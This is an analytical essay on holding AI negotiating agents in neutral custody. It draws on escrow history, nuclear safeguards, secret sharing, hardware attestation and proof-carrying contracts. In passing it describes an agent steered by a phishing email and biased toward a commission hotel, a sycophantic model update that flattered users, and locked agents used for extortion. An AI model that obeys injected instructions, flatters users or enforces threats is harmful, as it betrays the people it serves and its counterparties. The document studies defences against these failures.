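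The Accords also provided a way to collect from a state. A nine-member tribunal would hear claims, with each government appointing three members and those six choosing the other three. Its awards were enforceable in the courts of any nation. To pay awards against Iran, the parties set up a security account of $1 billion, which Iran had to top up whenever it fell below $500 million. The account was held in the Netherlands. A treaty on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal database, gives Algeria's central bank immunity from Dutch courts in matters relating to the account and its role as escrow agent. A companion treaty, also on Overheid.nl, protects the Dutch central bank and the depositary because their tasks are international and public.

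The problem arose after the money had left neutral custody. The New York Fed repaid the loans and was left with a surplus, for which the Accords set out no procedure. In 1982 Iran asked for the surplus to be returned. The United States replied that the tribunal had no jurisdiction and that the money should stay where it was until the two governments had negotiated. By March 1986 the balance was $485 million, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Award No. ITL 63-A15 (I:G)-FT* (1986). The tribunal held that the United States had made a binding promise to restore Iran's financial position and could not keep funds that the agreed purposes did not require. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Return $454 Million in Iran Funds* reports that Washington then agreed to hand over about $454 million in May 1987, more than six years after the exchange. A custody treaty for a delegate should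 therefore specify where every file, key and log goes at the end, and require the custodian to hold them until they are transferred.

The Algiers Accords are the best evidence that escrow can work between hostile states, but their main condition, that 52 hostages leave Iran, was unusually easy to check. Once the hostages had left, the main exchange was over. An AI agent's custodian would have to certify every day, perhaps for years, that nothing had changed inside a machine that outsiders can't see into.

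### Nuclear material in deposit and under seal

Nuclear inspectors have long done continuous custodial work. Article XII of the IAEA's Statute allows the agency to require a state to deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium with it, so that the state can't build up a stockpile. This applies to the agency's own projects and to other arrangements where the parties ask for its safeguards. The state can have the material back promptly on request, for peaceful use under the same controls. Article IX requires the agency to protect what it stores against sabotage, unauthorised removal and forcible seizure, and to spread it out so that no one country or region holds too much.

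The Statute also provides for checks on the custodian by requiring the agency's inspectors to examine the agency's own operations as well as those of member states. When inspectors visit a state, they have access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. The state's officials may accompany them but may not delay them.

In practice the deposit power has mattered less than inspection. From 1978 to 1982 governments discussed an international store for plutonium, but they failed to agree on one. Most material stays with its owner, often under seal. An inspector measures what is in a container, closes it with a seal that shows any tampering, and comes back later to check. The state can break the seal at any time, but it will have trouble hiding that it did. This arrangement is close to the form of custody in which the principal keeps the delegate on its own machines and the custodian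 controls changes.

The IAEA does own one large deposit, a reserve of low-enriched uranium that Kazakhstan hosts for countries that can't buy reactor fuel elsewhere. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, it contains 90 tonnes, typically enough for one full load of a large reactor. A local company, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, stores the uranium and is mainly responsible for its safety and security. The IAEA also needed transit agreements with Russia and China, because countries couldn't rely on the reserve if the uranium couldn't leave Kazakhstan.

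A neutral host for delegates could divide ownership, territory and operation in the same way, but it would be slow and expensive to set up. The Board approved the fuel bank in 2010, and the stock was not complete until December 2019. Donors pledged $150 million to cover setup and estimated running costs until 2036, whereas an ordinary software deposit costs less than £2,000 a year. The fuel bank's central promise also remains untested. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* quotes the operator as saying that no country had requested any of the reserve since it opened.

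### Sending Iran's uranium to Russia

A state can also send sensitive material to another state. On 28 December 2015, under its nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran shipped more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of low-enriched uranium to Russia. The cargo included all its material enriched to 20%, except fuel plates for a research reactor (DW, *Iran ships out all uranium in major step for nuclear deal*, 2015). Iran received natural uranium in return and could keep only 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium (Sanger and Kramer, *Iran Hands Over Stockpile of Enriched Uranium to Russia*, 2015). This was more a swap than a deposit, since Iran had no claim to get the same uranium back.

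Russia has offered to do something similar again. The Russian newspaper report *МИД Ирана прокомментировал предложение России вывезти запасы обогащенного урана* (Kommersant, October 2026) describes a plan in which Russia would take the highly enriched uranium, process it, and possibly return it for use in Iran's civilian nuclear plants. Iran would give up control of its most sensitive material but keep its claim to a nuclear programme. But in April 2026 the Kremlin said the United States had rejected the offer.

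Iran has since ruled it out too. On 11 November 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said that no enriched material would leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Before American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. Inspectors have been unable to verify how much survived or where it is. Russia could presumably store the uranium as well now as in 2015, but the two sides no longer both accept it as custodian. A treaty that places a delegate with a named state should therefore provide for a successor custodian.

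### Comparing warheads without revealing them

Disarmament inspectors have a problem much like the counterparty's. When a state presents a warhead for dismantling, they want to know that it is genuine, but the state won't show them how it works. A radiation measurement could tell them, but it would also reveal a good deal about the design. The template method is a way to check the warhead without revealing its design to the inspectors.

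1. Both sides agree on a reference warhead that is very likely to be genuine, such as one that inspectors pick at random from a deployed missile.
2. A detector measures its radiation behind an information barrier, a set of electronics that keeps the reading from the inspectors and that both sides have examined beforehand.
3. The parties store the reading, which is the template, under joint seals, so that neither can read or replace it alone without leaving signs.
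4. When the state presents another item, the device measures it, compares the result with the template and displays only whether they match.

Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built a prototype of this kind, the Trusted Radiation Identification System. No treaty has yet relied on templates to authenticate warheads, so the method has been tested in laboratories but not against a state with a strong motive to cheat.

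In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a version that avoids recording the secret. The owner preloads a set of detectors with the negative of the reading that a genuine warhead should give. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same total, so the inspectors see a flat result and learn nothing about the design. The owner could preload a set to match a fake, so the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the new item. Half the time the doctored set is used on the reference warhead, and the result is visibly wrong. Over five independent rounds, a cheating owner would escape detection about 3% of the time.

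The comparison is easier for a delegate's files, because a fingerprint serves as a template without measurement error and normally reveals nothing about the contents. It can, however, expose a secret part that is short. Suppose the counterparty has everything in the deposit except a walk-away price, which it knows to be a whole number of dollars up to 10,000. It can compute all 10,000 possible fingerprints and see which one matches. The principal can prevent this by adding a long random number to the deposit before anyone takes the fingerprint.

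The hardest part of the template method is choosing the reference warhead, because if it is fake, later matches don't show that other warheads are real. Likewise, a matching fingerprint shows that the running delegate is the one in the deposit, but not that the deposited delegate was what the principal claimed.

### What carries over to weights

Unlike uranium, an agent's weights can be copied. Once Iran had shipped part of its uranium stock away, it no longer had that part, and an inspector who finds a kilogram missing from a store knows that something is wrong. With weights, however, a principal can deposit the files and keep a perfect copy, and a thief can copy them from the custodian's machines while leaving the originals in place with the same fingerprint. Returning a deposit also gives less assurance, because the custodian can't easily prove that it kept no copy.

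So custody can't take a delegate away from its principal the way shipment abroad took uranium away from Iran. But it can control which copy has authority to act. A spare copy at home does little harm if its offers bind nobody, although the principal could use it to test inputs that might steer the authorized copy. The treaty could provide that an offer commits the state only if it carries a particular digital signature. The custodian would generate the signing key inside a tamper-resistant chip built never to release it. The parties could then account for one chip in a known place, much as inspectors account for a container of uranium.

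The use of seals carries over well to files, because a fingerprint also shows whether a file has been altered. The nuclear storage rules help less with secrecy, because they are mainly meant to stop people from removing or damaging the material, whereas someone can take the most valuable thing in a delegate's prompt just by reading it.

### Data embassies

Even a well-designed site stands on some country's soil, where police can search it and courts can order its operators to hand over what it holds. Estonia has addressed this problem for its own records. Under an agreement signed in 2017, it keeps backups of important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, known as a data embassy, so that the government can keep working if a cyberattack or invasion cuts off the servers at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian premises without permission, and the equipment and data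 are immune from search and seizure.

The two countries wrote a special treaty because ordinary embassy law was made for diplomatic missions, and it was unclear whether a room of servers would qualify. The treaty shows that a host state will give machines this kind of protection, at least for a friendly government that wants to store backups. A host might be more reluctant to shelter the AI negotiator of a country in a dangerous dispute.

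However, the data embassy is a flawed model for neutral custody because its immunity protects Estonia, which also controls the servers. If a principal ran its delegate in its own data embassy, it could retune the delegate at will, and the immunity would keep the counterparty's inspectors out. For neutral custody, the immunity must belong to the custodian, as it did when the Netherlands protected Algeria's central bank, and the treaty must guarantee entry to both sides' inspectors. Even then, the treaty restrains a host government only as long as that government complies with it.

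### Computing sites that both sides could trust

Some recent proposals for AI agreements would put computing hardware beyond the control of the state that uses it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their more speculative options is to house many American AI chips in a jurisdiction where the United States has little control. The United States could still use them remotely to train and run models, but if it broke its commitment, the host might seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest note that Harack and colleagues discussed a similar idea in 2025 as part of verifying international agreements.

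These chips would be a bond, something valuable that a state loses if it misbehaves. With a delegate, the custodian instead holds the agent whose conduct is in question. One site could serve both purposes by running several states' delegates on chips that those states stand to lose. The three difficulties that Patell and Guest find in escrow between states then apply to delegates to different degrees.

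One question is when the depositor should get its property back. If the date is fixed, a state can behave well until then and attack the next day. Chips avoid this problem because the state can use them without ever taking them home. Custody of an AI delegate has a natural end date if the delegate negotiates a single treaty, but not if it administers a ceasefire. Near the end of any fixed term, the other party to the ceasefire would have to assume that the principal was about to retune the delegate, so indefinite custody with a long notice period seems better in that case.

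The size of the deposit is the next difficulty. A sum large enough to deter an aggressive state may be more than any government would agree to hand over. Powerful AI might also make its owner so rich that a sum that seems enormous today would later be trivial. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Custody of the delegate itself partly avoids this problem, because the custodian directly prevents secret changes rather than relying only on the fear of a penalty. The problem still applies if the treaty also requires a bond against open withdrawal.

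A state with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force. The holder could threaten to destroy the deposit as soon as it saw the state attack another country, so the state would have to strike the holder and that country at once. A principal has less reason to raid a custodian to recover its delegate, since it probably already has a copy, but it might still want the signing key. To leave the principal little to gain from a raid, the custodian should be able to erase the key quickly, and the counterparty should treat any loss of contact with the site as the end of the commitment.

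Patell and Guest also explain why a government might want something firmer than a promise. A state's intentions can change with its leaders, so a sincere assurance today may be worthless after an election or a coup. A delegate in custody would keep the instructions of the government that deposited it until a later government withdrew it, and the counterparty would see the withdrawal. This is an advantage over a speech or a written policy. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept mechanisms like escrow at present, and they don't claim it should.

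### Which public custodian?

The table compares the main candidates. The ratings are rough judgments, because none of these bodies has held an AI delegate for two rival states.

| Candidate | Immunity | Technical skill | Acceptability to both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General, as depositary | Strong, under the UN's own treaties | Enough for fingerprints and notices, but not for running models | High for clerical work, doubtful for secrets |
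| IAEA, or a new agency like it | In every member state, for the agency and its staff | Long practice with seals and inspections; would have to recruit AI engineers | Broad membership, but a state under inspection may stop cooperating |
| Central bank of a third country | By special treaty, as in the Netherlands | Good at secure records and payments, with little experience of hosting models | Worked between Iran and the United States |
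| Third state with a data-embassy site | By treaty with each user | Potentially high, if it hires a capable operator | Depends on its relations with each side, which can sour |
| New body run jointly by the two sides | Whatever they and the host agree | As high as they are willing to pay for | Probably the highest, if they can agree to create it |

Technical skill is the easiest of these to obtain. The IAEA relies on a metallurgical plant to run its fuel bank, and a public custodian could also hire a cloud company to run its machines, provided the company's engineers could not change a delegate on their own. Immunity takes longer but is mostly a matter of drafting, and the Dutch and Luxembourg treaties are usable models. Acceptability is the hardest to obtain, and Russia's experience with Iran's uranium suggests that a custodian can lose it when the parties need it most.

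For a first agreement between rival states, dividing the work among several institutions, as the Algiers Accords did, looks more promising than giving it all to one candidate. An existing depositary could keep the fingerprints and circulate notices of change. A third country could provide the site, under a treaty that protects the custodian and admits both sides' inspectors. A tribunal with members from each side and a neutral group could hear complaints. The signing key would remain the weak point, because whoever controls it can speak for a state. The parties could entrust it to the host country or split it so that nobody can use it alone.

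## Custody divided among several holders

Supporters of threshold custody would split control of a delegate's files as well as its signing key. At least *k* of *n* holders would have to act together, so one dishonest holder could not change anything alone.

The case for several holders is strongest where cheating leaves no trace. An insider's fraud or a government's secret order could compromise a single custodian without any visible change in its daily reports. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) observe in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that research on cooperating AI agents often assumes a trusted central mediator. They doubt that reputation keeps such a mediator honest, and point to the antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions. If agents rely on a mediator to vouch for each other's parameters, one of them can bribe it to misreport, and the mediator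 risks little because no single agent can prove the cheating. With a threshold of three, the briber has to bribe three institutions, and any institution it approaches may report the attempt.

Dividing custody also makes agreement easier. Rival states may never find one body that both trust, as the quarrel over Iran's uranium suggests. With several holders, each side can tolerate one or two that it dislikes, provided those can't reach the threshold by themselves. Blockchain Commons, which develops methods for safeguarding digital assets, argues similarly that if no party ever has all the material for a cryptographic key, there is no single point of failure or compromise.

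### Splitting the key

The standard method is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. With five holders and a threshold of three, custody of a delegate would work like this:

1. The parties agree on the deposit and record its fingerprint.
2. A program encrypts the deposit with a long random key. Anyone can store the encrypted files, since nobody can read them without the key.
3. The program splits the key into five shares, gives one to each holder and erases the original.
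4. To load the delegate, three holders send their shares to the machine that will run it. The machine rebuilds the key and decrypts the files.
5. To change the delegate, three holders approve the fingerprint of the new version, and the program encrypts it under a new key and splits that key again.

A toy example shows how the split works. Let the key be 6. The program picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve 6 + 3*x* + 2*x*². The first holder receives the curve's value at *x* = 1, the second its value at *x* = 2, and so on, which gives shares of 11, 20, 33, 50 and 71. Three points fix a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work back to its value at *x* = 0, which is the key. The first three compute 3 × 11 − 3 × 20 + 33 = 6. Two holders are stuck, because for every key they might guess, some curve passes through it and both of their points. (Real systems use enormous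 numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing at all.)

The weights themselves can also be split. private.me advertises a product that cuts a model into 4-megabyte chunks, spreads shares of them over several storage sites, and checks the rebuilt model against its fingerprint. In Shamir's method, though, each share is as large as the secret, so five shares of a one-terabyte model would take up five terabytes, while a share of the key takes a few dozen bytes.

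The principal presumably still has a copy of the files, so divided custody must cover the signing key too. The parties can generate that key where the principal cannot access it and encrypt it together with the deposit. A delegate can then make a binding offer only if three holders have unlocked it.

### Three of five

If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that exactly three of the five are corrupt is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the chances of four or five being corrupt brings the total to about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single custodian.

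A higher threshold makes a secret change harder but deadlock more likely. The last column of the table is based on each holder having an independent 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to act when the parties need a legitimate change.

| Holders needed, out of five | Chance that enough are corrupt to make a secret change | Chance that too few will act on a legitimate one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
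| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent. Suppose each holder still has a 10% chance of being corrupt, but half of that comes from something that would affect all five at once, such as a court order in the country where they are all based or a back door in the key-storage device they all bought. The chance that at least three are corrupt is about 5.1%. Adding more holders would barely reduce it, because the shared 5% risk would remain.

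The choice of holders matters more than their number. If a change requires three of five holders, no country should host more than two. A government that controls two holders can't make a change alone, and it can't block one because the other three are enough to make it. If the threshold is four, two holders can block a change.

Appointments can also undermine independence. Suppose each side names two holders and those four choose a fifth, on the model of the tribunal that Iran and the United States set up. If the threshold is three and the principal's two appointees do whatever it asks, the principal needs only the fifth holder. The arrangement then depends on that holder as it would on a single custodian, with a 10% chance of being corrupt. A threshold of four solves this, because the principal would also need one of the counterparty's appointees.

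The two sides could do without neutral holders by splitting the key in two and keeping half each. Neither could then change the delegate alone. But if a power cut shut the delegate down, either side could refuse to reload it when that suited them, and nobody could overrule the refusal. Neutral holders are useful here mainly for breaking such deadlocks.

Whether dividing custody is worthwhile depends on the stakes. In the two-firm example, the principal earns about 17.5 if the rival is 90% confident in the lock, and just under 18 if the rival is 99.1% confident, which is what three honest-looking holders out of five would justify. The four extra custodians therefore add about 0.4, which may be less than they charge. Two companies negotiating a supply contract probably don't need them. The case for them is much stronger in a ceasefire or a border treaty, where a one-in-ten chance of secret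 retuning could lead a government to refuse the whole arrangement.

### The copy that runs

A divided key controls who may load the delegate, but some machine still has to run it. Once three of the five holders have released their shares, the whole delegate is decrypted in that machine's memory. The machine's operator could then copy the weights, read the prompt or alter either one without needing another share. If the machine is an ordinary server, dividing the key among five holders is not much safer than using one custodian. Multiparty computation can spread a calculation over several machines so that none of them sees all of it, but the machines have to exchange so much data that the technique is still poorly suited to large language models.

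Hardware attestation is the more practical answer. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* uses an industry consortium's definition of confidential computing, which is protecting data while a processor uses it by computing inside a sealed enclave that can attest to its contents. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that the machine's operator can't read it, and signs a statement of the enclave's contents with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A holder can check the signature and release its share only to a machine running the approved software. The holders must still trust the manufacturer to have designed the chip well and guarded its own keys. They must also trust the site, because someone with physical access may be able to extract a chip's key and forge its statements. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* argues that security is only as good as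 the least secure chip and data centre in use. Running a secure site takes a lot of work. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders, and a hostile intelligence service would be harder to stop than either.

### Releasing a key only to a proven machine

NVIDIA, the chip maker, has published a reference design that makes attestation a condition for decrypting a model. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, it goes as follows:

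1. The model's provider builds and signs an image, the package of software that will run the model. It encrypts the model and writes a policy setting the conditions for releasing the key.
2. The site's operator launches the image inside an enclave the size of a whole virtual machine.
3. A verifier sends a random number that it will use only once. The machine answers with evidence about its processor, graphics chip (GPU) and software, bound to that number so that nobody can replay an old answer.
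4. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects unexpected software or firmware, stale evidence and disabled security features.
5. A key broker confirms the result and sends the key over a secure channel. The machine decrypts the model in protected memory and begins to take requests.

The system must withhold the key if anything fails to match, according to NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*. The check covers more than the model. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* explains that changing the startup software, the drivers, the program that serves the model or any policy-relevant configuration changes the measurements, and that someone must approve the new ones before the keys are released again.

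This design protects a model's developer from the company that hosts the model. If the principal builds the image and writes the policy, attestation proves only that the machine runs what the principal wanted. For custody, the holders would have to approve both the image and the policy. Each of the five holders could also run its own key broker, check the evidence independently, and send its share directly to the enclave. The enclave would rebuild the key once it had three shares, so no single broker could release the delegate.

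The policy also has to specify exact files. Practical CoCo's *Key Release*, a guide with no named author, distinguishes systems that release a key only to one exact version of a program from those that release it to any version with the developer's signature. Under the second rule, a principal who holds the developer's signing key could retune the delegate, sign the new version and still receive the released key.

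The weights need a separate check because a machine usually loads them from disk after attestation has covered the startup software. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, uses a method that Android phones also use to detect tampering with their system files. The software divides the weights into blocks and combines the blocks' fingerprints into a single fingerprint, and the machine checks every block against that fingerprint while reading. These checks could still miss the system prompt, since a program often sends it with each request, so the parties would have to build the prompt into the attested software image.

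In September 2026 OPAQUE, another confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own machines. The developer signs the conditions under which anyone may decrypt the weights, and can withdraw access later if the conditions change. The exchange is much like NVIDIA's. A key broker checks the attestation and seals the decryption key so that only the attested program can open it (Help Net Security, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026).

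OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, but the public release is only a developer preview. Its quick-start demo runs the broker and the protected program together as one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 of its tests pass, but they check the protocol's logic and skip the GPU's cryptographic verification. To find out whether the hardware part works, a developer has to test it on the machine that will run the model.

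A more serious limit, as Help Net Security notes, is that a valid signature looks the same whether it came from the chip or from an attacker who had extracted the chip's key. OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this, and refers readers to the research on physical attacks. All five holders would be checking a signature from the same chip, so one stolen key would fool them all. The parties could run the delegate at two sites, on chips from different makers, and compare the answers, although small numerical differences between the chips would cause some false alarms.

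### Commitment by smart contract

Some researchers would rather not depend on a named custodian. One alternative is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers keep and none can alter alone. After two parties put money and rules into the contract, it pays out according to those rules. Sun and colleagues propose mechanisms of this kind for AI agents and distinguish two ways of making them trustworthy.

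One option is to attach a mathematical proof that the agreed model produced each output. In 2023, producing the proof took 10 to 20 times as long as running the model, for networks about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That figure is now outdated. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported proving an inference by a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. A government could wait that long before sending a diplomatic note, but a trading agent could not, and many delegates will use larger models.

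The other way is to let agents act, watch them, and confiscate the deposit of any that cheat. This takes little computation, and most deployed systems worked this way in 2023. However, it fails when a single act of cheating can earn far more than the deposit, and Sun and colleagues cite a case where someone exploited such a mismatch and caused a $20 million loss. They also warn that whoever processes other people's commitments can profit from seeing them early. On blockchains, the operators who order transactions can read a pending trade and insert their own just before it. A delegate whose walk-away price passed through such a system in readable form would be easy to exploit.

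Deployment since then has dealt mostly with identity and payment. Davide Crapis, a co-author of the paper, now leads the Ethereum Foundation's AI team, which launched a standard for identifying AI agents in January 2026. The foundation launched zkAPI in October, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models* (2026). With zkAPI, a user proves that a funded account backs a request without revealing which one, then sends the prompt directly to the model's provider. The proof covers the payment but does not show which model answered.

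### Binding the agent's actions

The parties could set limits on what an agent can do instead of fixing its files. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) run the agent inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its only access to the outside world. The two parties sign a contract written in a formal language. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof checks as correct. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but checking it is easy.

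In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating. Later, an email posing as the visa office asks the agent to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries to do so, and the Airlock blocks that too. Neither action has a valid proof, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the agent's bias or the fraud. When the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the agency 300 euros without asking the family.

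For the two firms, the clause could require output to equal 6. The principal could retune its delegate every night, and the Airlock would still reject an order to produce 4.5. The rival would get the assurance it wanted while the principal kept the weights. When a principal needs to make a commitment this definite, the method looks better than custody because it allows any change to the agent that doesn't affect the promised conduct.

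Many delegates have tasks that are harder to specify in a contract. The counterparty reads and signs the contract, so the contract can't include a secret walk-away price, and "bargain in good faith" has no obvious formal definition. For questions of judgement, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert" at signing, such as a particular model with a particular prompt, whose verdict the contract treats as true. Someone then has to keep that model and prompt unchanged, which is a smaller version of the custody problem. The parties also need accurate descriptions of what each tool does. They verify the Airlock by remote attestation, so they still have to trust a chip.

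### Proving that a file still exists

Proof of retention lets a holder show that it still has a file without handing it over. Someone registers the file's fingerprint at the start. A checker then regularly picks random blocks of the file, and the holder returns a short proof that it has them. If 1% of the blocks were missing, a check of 300 random blocks would expose the loss about 95% of the time. This would suit a promise like the one Anthropic made in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. It would also let a counterparty confirm that a reference copy will be available if a dispute arises.

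As with any stored copy, the retained file may not be the one in use, as OPAQUE (2026) also notes for models with downloadable weights. The proof does not show that the registered file was ever a working model either, since a holder could retain a file of zeros just as well. To cover the running copy, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's draft for an internet standard, proposes signing every output to tie it to a particular model version and configuration. A counterparty could then check each offer as it arrived, if it trusted the machine that signed it.

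### Disputes and exceptions

People who favor courts and treaty bodies object that a program can only apply rules somebody wrote in advance. If a coup left two governments each claiming to be the counterparty whose consent a change requires, the holders couldn't tell from a fingerprint which one to ask. If a delegate confused two currencies and the counterparty, which was profiting from the mistake, refused to allow a repair, software would treat that refusal like any other. An arbitrator could ask whether it was in good faith. The dispute over the surplus from Iran's frozen assets was a real case that needed a tribunal's judgement. Ciliberto and colleagues accept the general point, writing that enforcing a contract's clauses can't repair an agreement whose terms are wrong.

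The objection is most damaging to smart contracts that nobody can override. It is less damaging to threshold custody, because the holders are institutions whose staff can hear both sides before they release a share. But an institution that guards keys well may be bad at judging disputes. If five holders each judge a coup for themselves, the delegate's fate may depend on which three answer first. It seems better to let a tribunal decide and to bind the holders to carry out its rulings unless a ruling is plainly forged.

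Suspending the delegate in an emergency should require fewer holders than changing it. The parties could let any two of the five holders suspend the delegate and require four to alter it. If each holder has a 10% chance of being corrupt, there is about an 8% chance that at least two are, and they could halt the talks to please one side. Everyone would see the halt, though, and the counterparty could stop relying on the delegate at once.

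## The case for leaving the agent with its principal

Every form of custody takes away the principal's freedom to change its own agent without asking. Some people think no commitment is worth that loss. In their view, whoever answers for an agent must be able to correct it. If a delegate accepts a ruinous price or leaks a customer's records, the principal bears the consequences, while the custodian has only kept the files as the contract required. To these critics, it seems unfair to leave the principal with the responsibility but not the control. It also seems unsafe, because the principal usually has the strongest reason to notice a fault and the best idea of how to fix it.

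### Correcting a fault at once

In April 2025 OpenAI had to undo a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, one of the models that powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched the early signs over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old model back first, and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

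OpenAI's tests before the launch had looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. It now suspects that several changes, each of which seemed helpful on its own, combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A custodian would not have caught the problem either, because it checks whether the running copy matches the deposit, and this copy would have matched.

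Under the custody contract described earlier, the principal would have needed the counterparty's written consent for both the Sunday patch and the Monday rollback, unless an exception covered them. This requirement is especially awkward when the fault is sycophancy, because a negotiator that is too eager to please gives things away. The counterparty profits from the fault and so has little reason to consent quickly.

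OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model that worked on its own for long periods failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI dealt with the immediate danger by pausing access to the model. It then turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before it restored limited access. The company notes that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which would also be true of a delegate that bargains for weeks.

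### Legal duties to correct or withdraw

European law will soon require some developers to act this quickly. According to *Article 20*, a page of the European Commission's guide to the EU AI Act, a provider with reason to think that its "high-risk" system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. "High-risk" is a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed this duty. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A delegate that negotiates steel prices is probably not high-risk, but one that sets workers' terms might be.

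The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products on the European market. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or of a severe security incident. A full notification must follow within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Article 13 adds a duty to fix, withdraw or recall a product that doesn't meet the Act's requirements, as the guide *Take corrective measures and cooperate with market surveillance* explains. The obligations other than reporting apply from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Get Ready* (2026).

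According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, products already on the market by then will generally escape those later obligations unless someone substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty applies to products of any age. A manufacturer could therefore have to report a security hole within a day while a custody contract forbids it to fix it. Under Article 22 (official text on EUR-Lex), anyone who substantially modifies a product and makes it available takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part affected. A custodian who repaired delegates on its own initiative might fall under that rule.

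These laws would make it risky to sign a contract that forbids both repairing an agent and switching it off. A contract that forbids only unapproved alterations would be less risky, because both laws list withdrawal as an alternative to correction. The words "as appropriate" in the AI Act still allow a regulator to insist on a repair where switching the agent off would do harm.

### What a locked agent can threaten

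Commitment can be dangerous even when the agent works as its principal intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because whoever can make a credible promise can usually also make a credible threat. For example, ransomware works better if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. Someone who controls weapons through an AI system could back complicated demands with credible threats.

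In the two-firm example, the principal could also use custody for extortion. Suppose it deposits a delegate that will produce 12, enough to wipe out the margin, unless the rival pays 15. Without custody, the rival would ignore the threat, because carrying it out would cost the principal its own profit of 16. With a lock that nobody can open, the rival can pay and keep 1, or refuse and earn nothing, so it pays and the principal collects 31.

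The rival could protect itself by locking in a delegate that never pays before the other firm commits. Hammond and colleagues mention the danger of such a "commitment race", in which each side hurries to bind itself first. If neither firm learns of the other's commitment in time, the threatening delegate produces 12 and both firms earn nothing. The milder commitment to produce 6 has the same flaw, because if both firms lock it in at once, total output is 12 and the margin is zero.

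A lock also stops the principal from adjusting the agent when circumstances change. Suppose demand falls, so that the margin drops to 6 minus total output. A delegate locked into producing 6 earns its principal nothing, whereas two unlocked firms would each produce 2 and earn 4. The lock gains the principal 2 if demand holds and loses it 4 if demand falls, so it is worth having only if the chance of a fall is below one in three.

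Hammond and colleagues illustrate the loss of recourse with the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, known as Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, it would have left little chance to call off the attack. They also describe an American missile-defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted it. The second case is rather weak support for leaving control with the principal, because the operators had control and didn't use it.

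The paper accepts some commitments by AI agents, but recommends limits on where agents may make them and ways to renegotiate them fairly. It also favors institutions, such as rules on who pays for the harm an agent causes, that build trust without a commitment device that somebody could misuse.

### Another copy to steal

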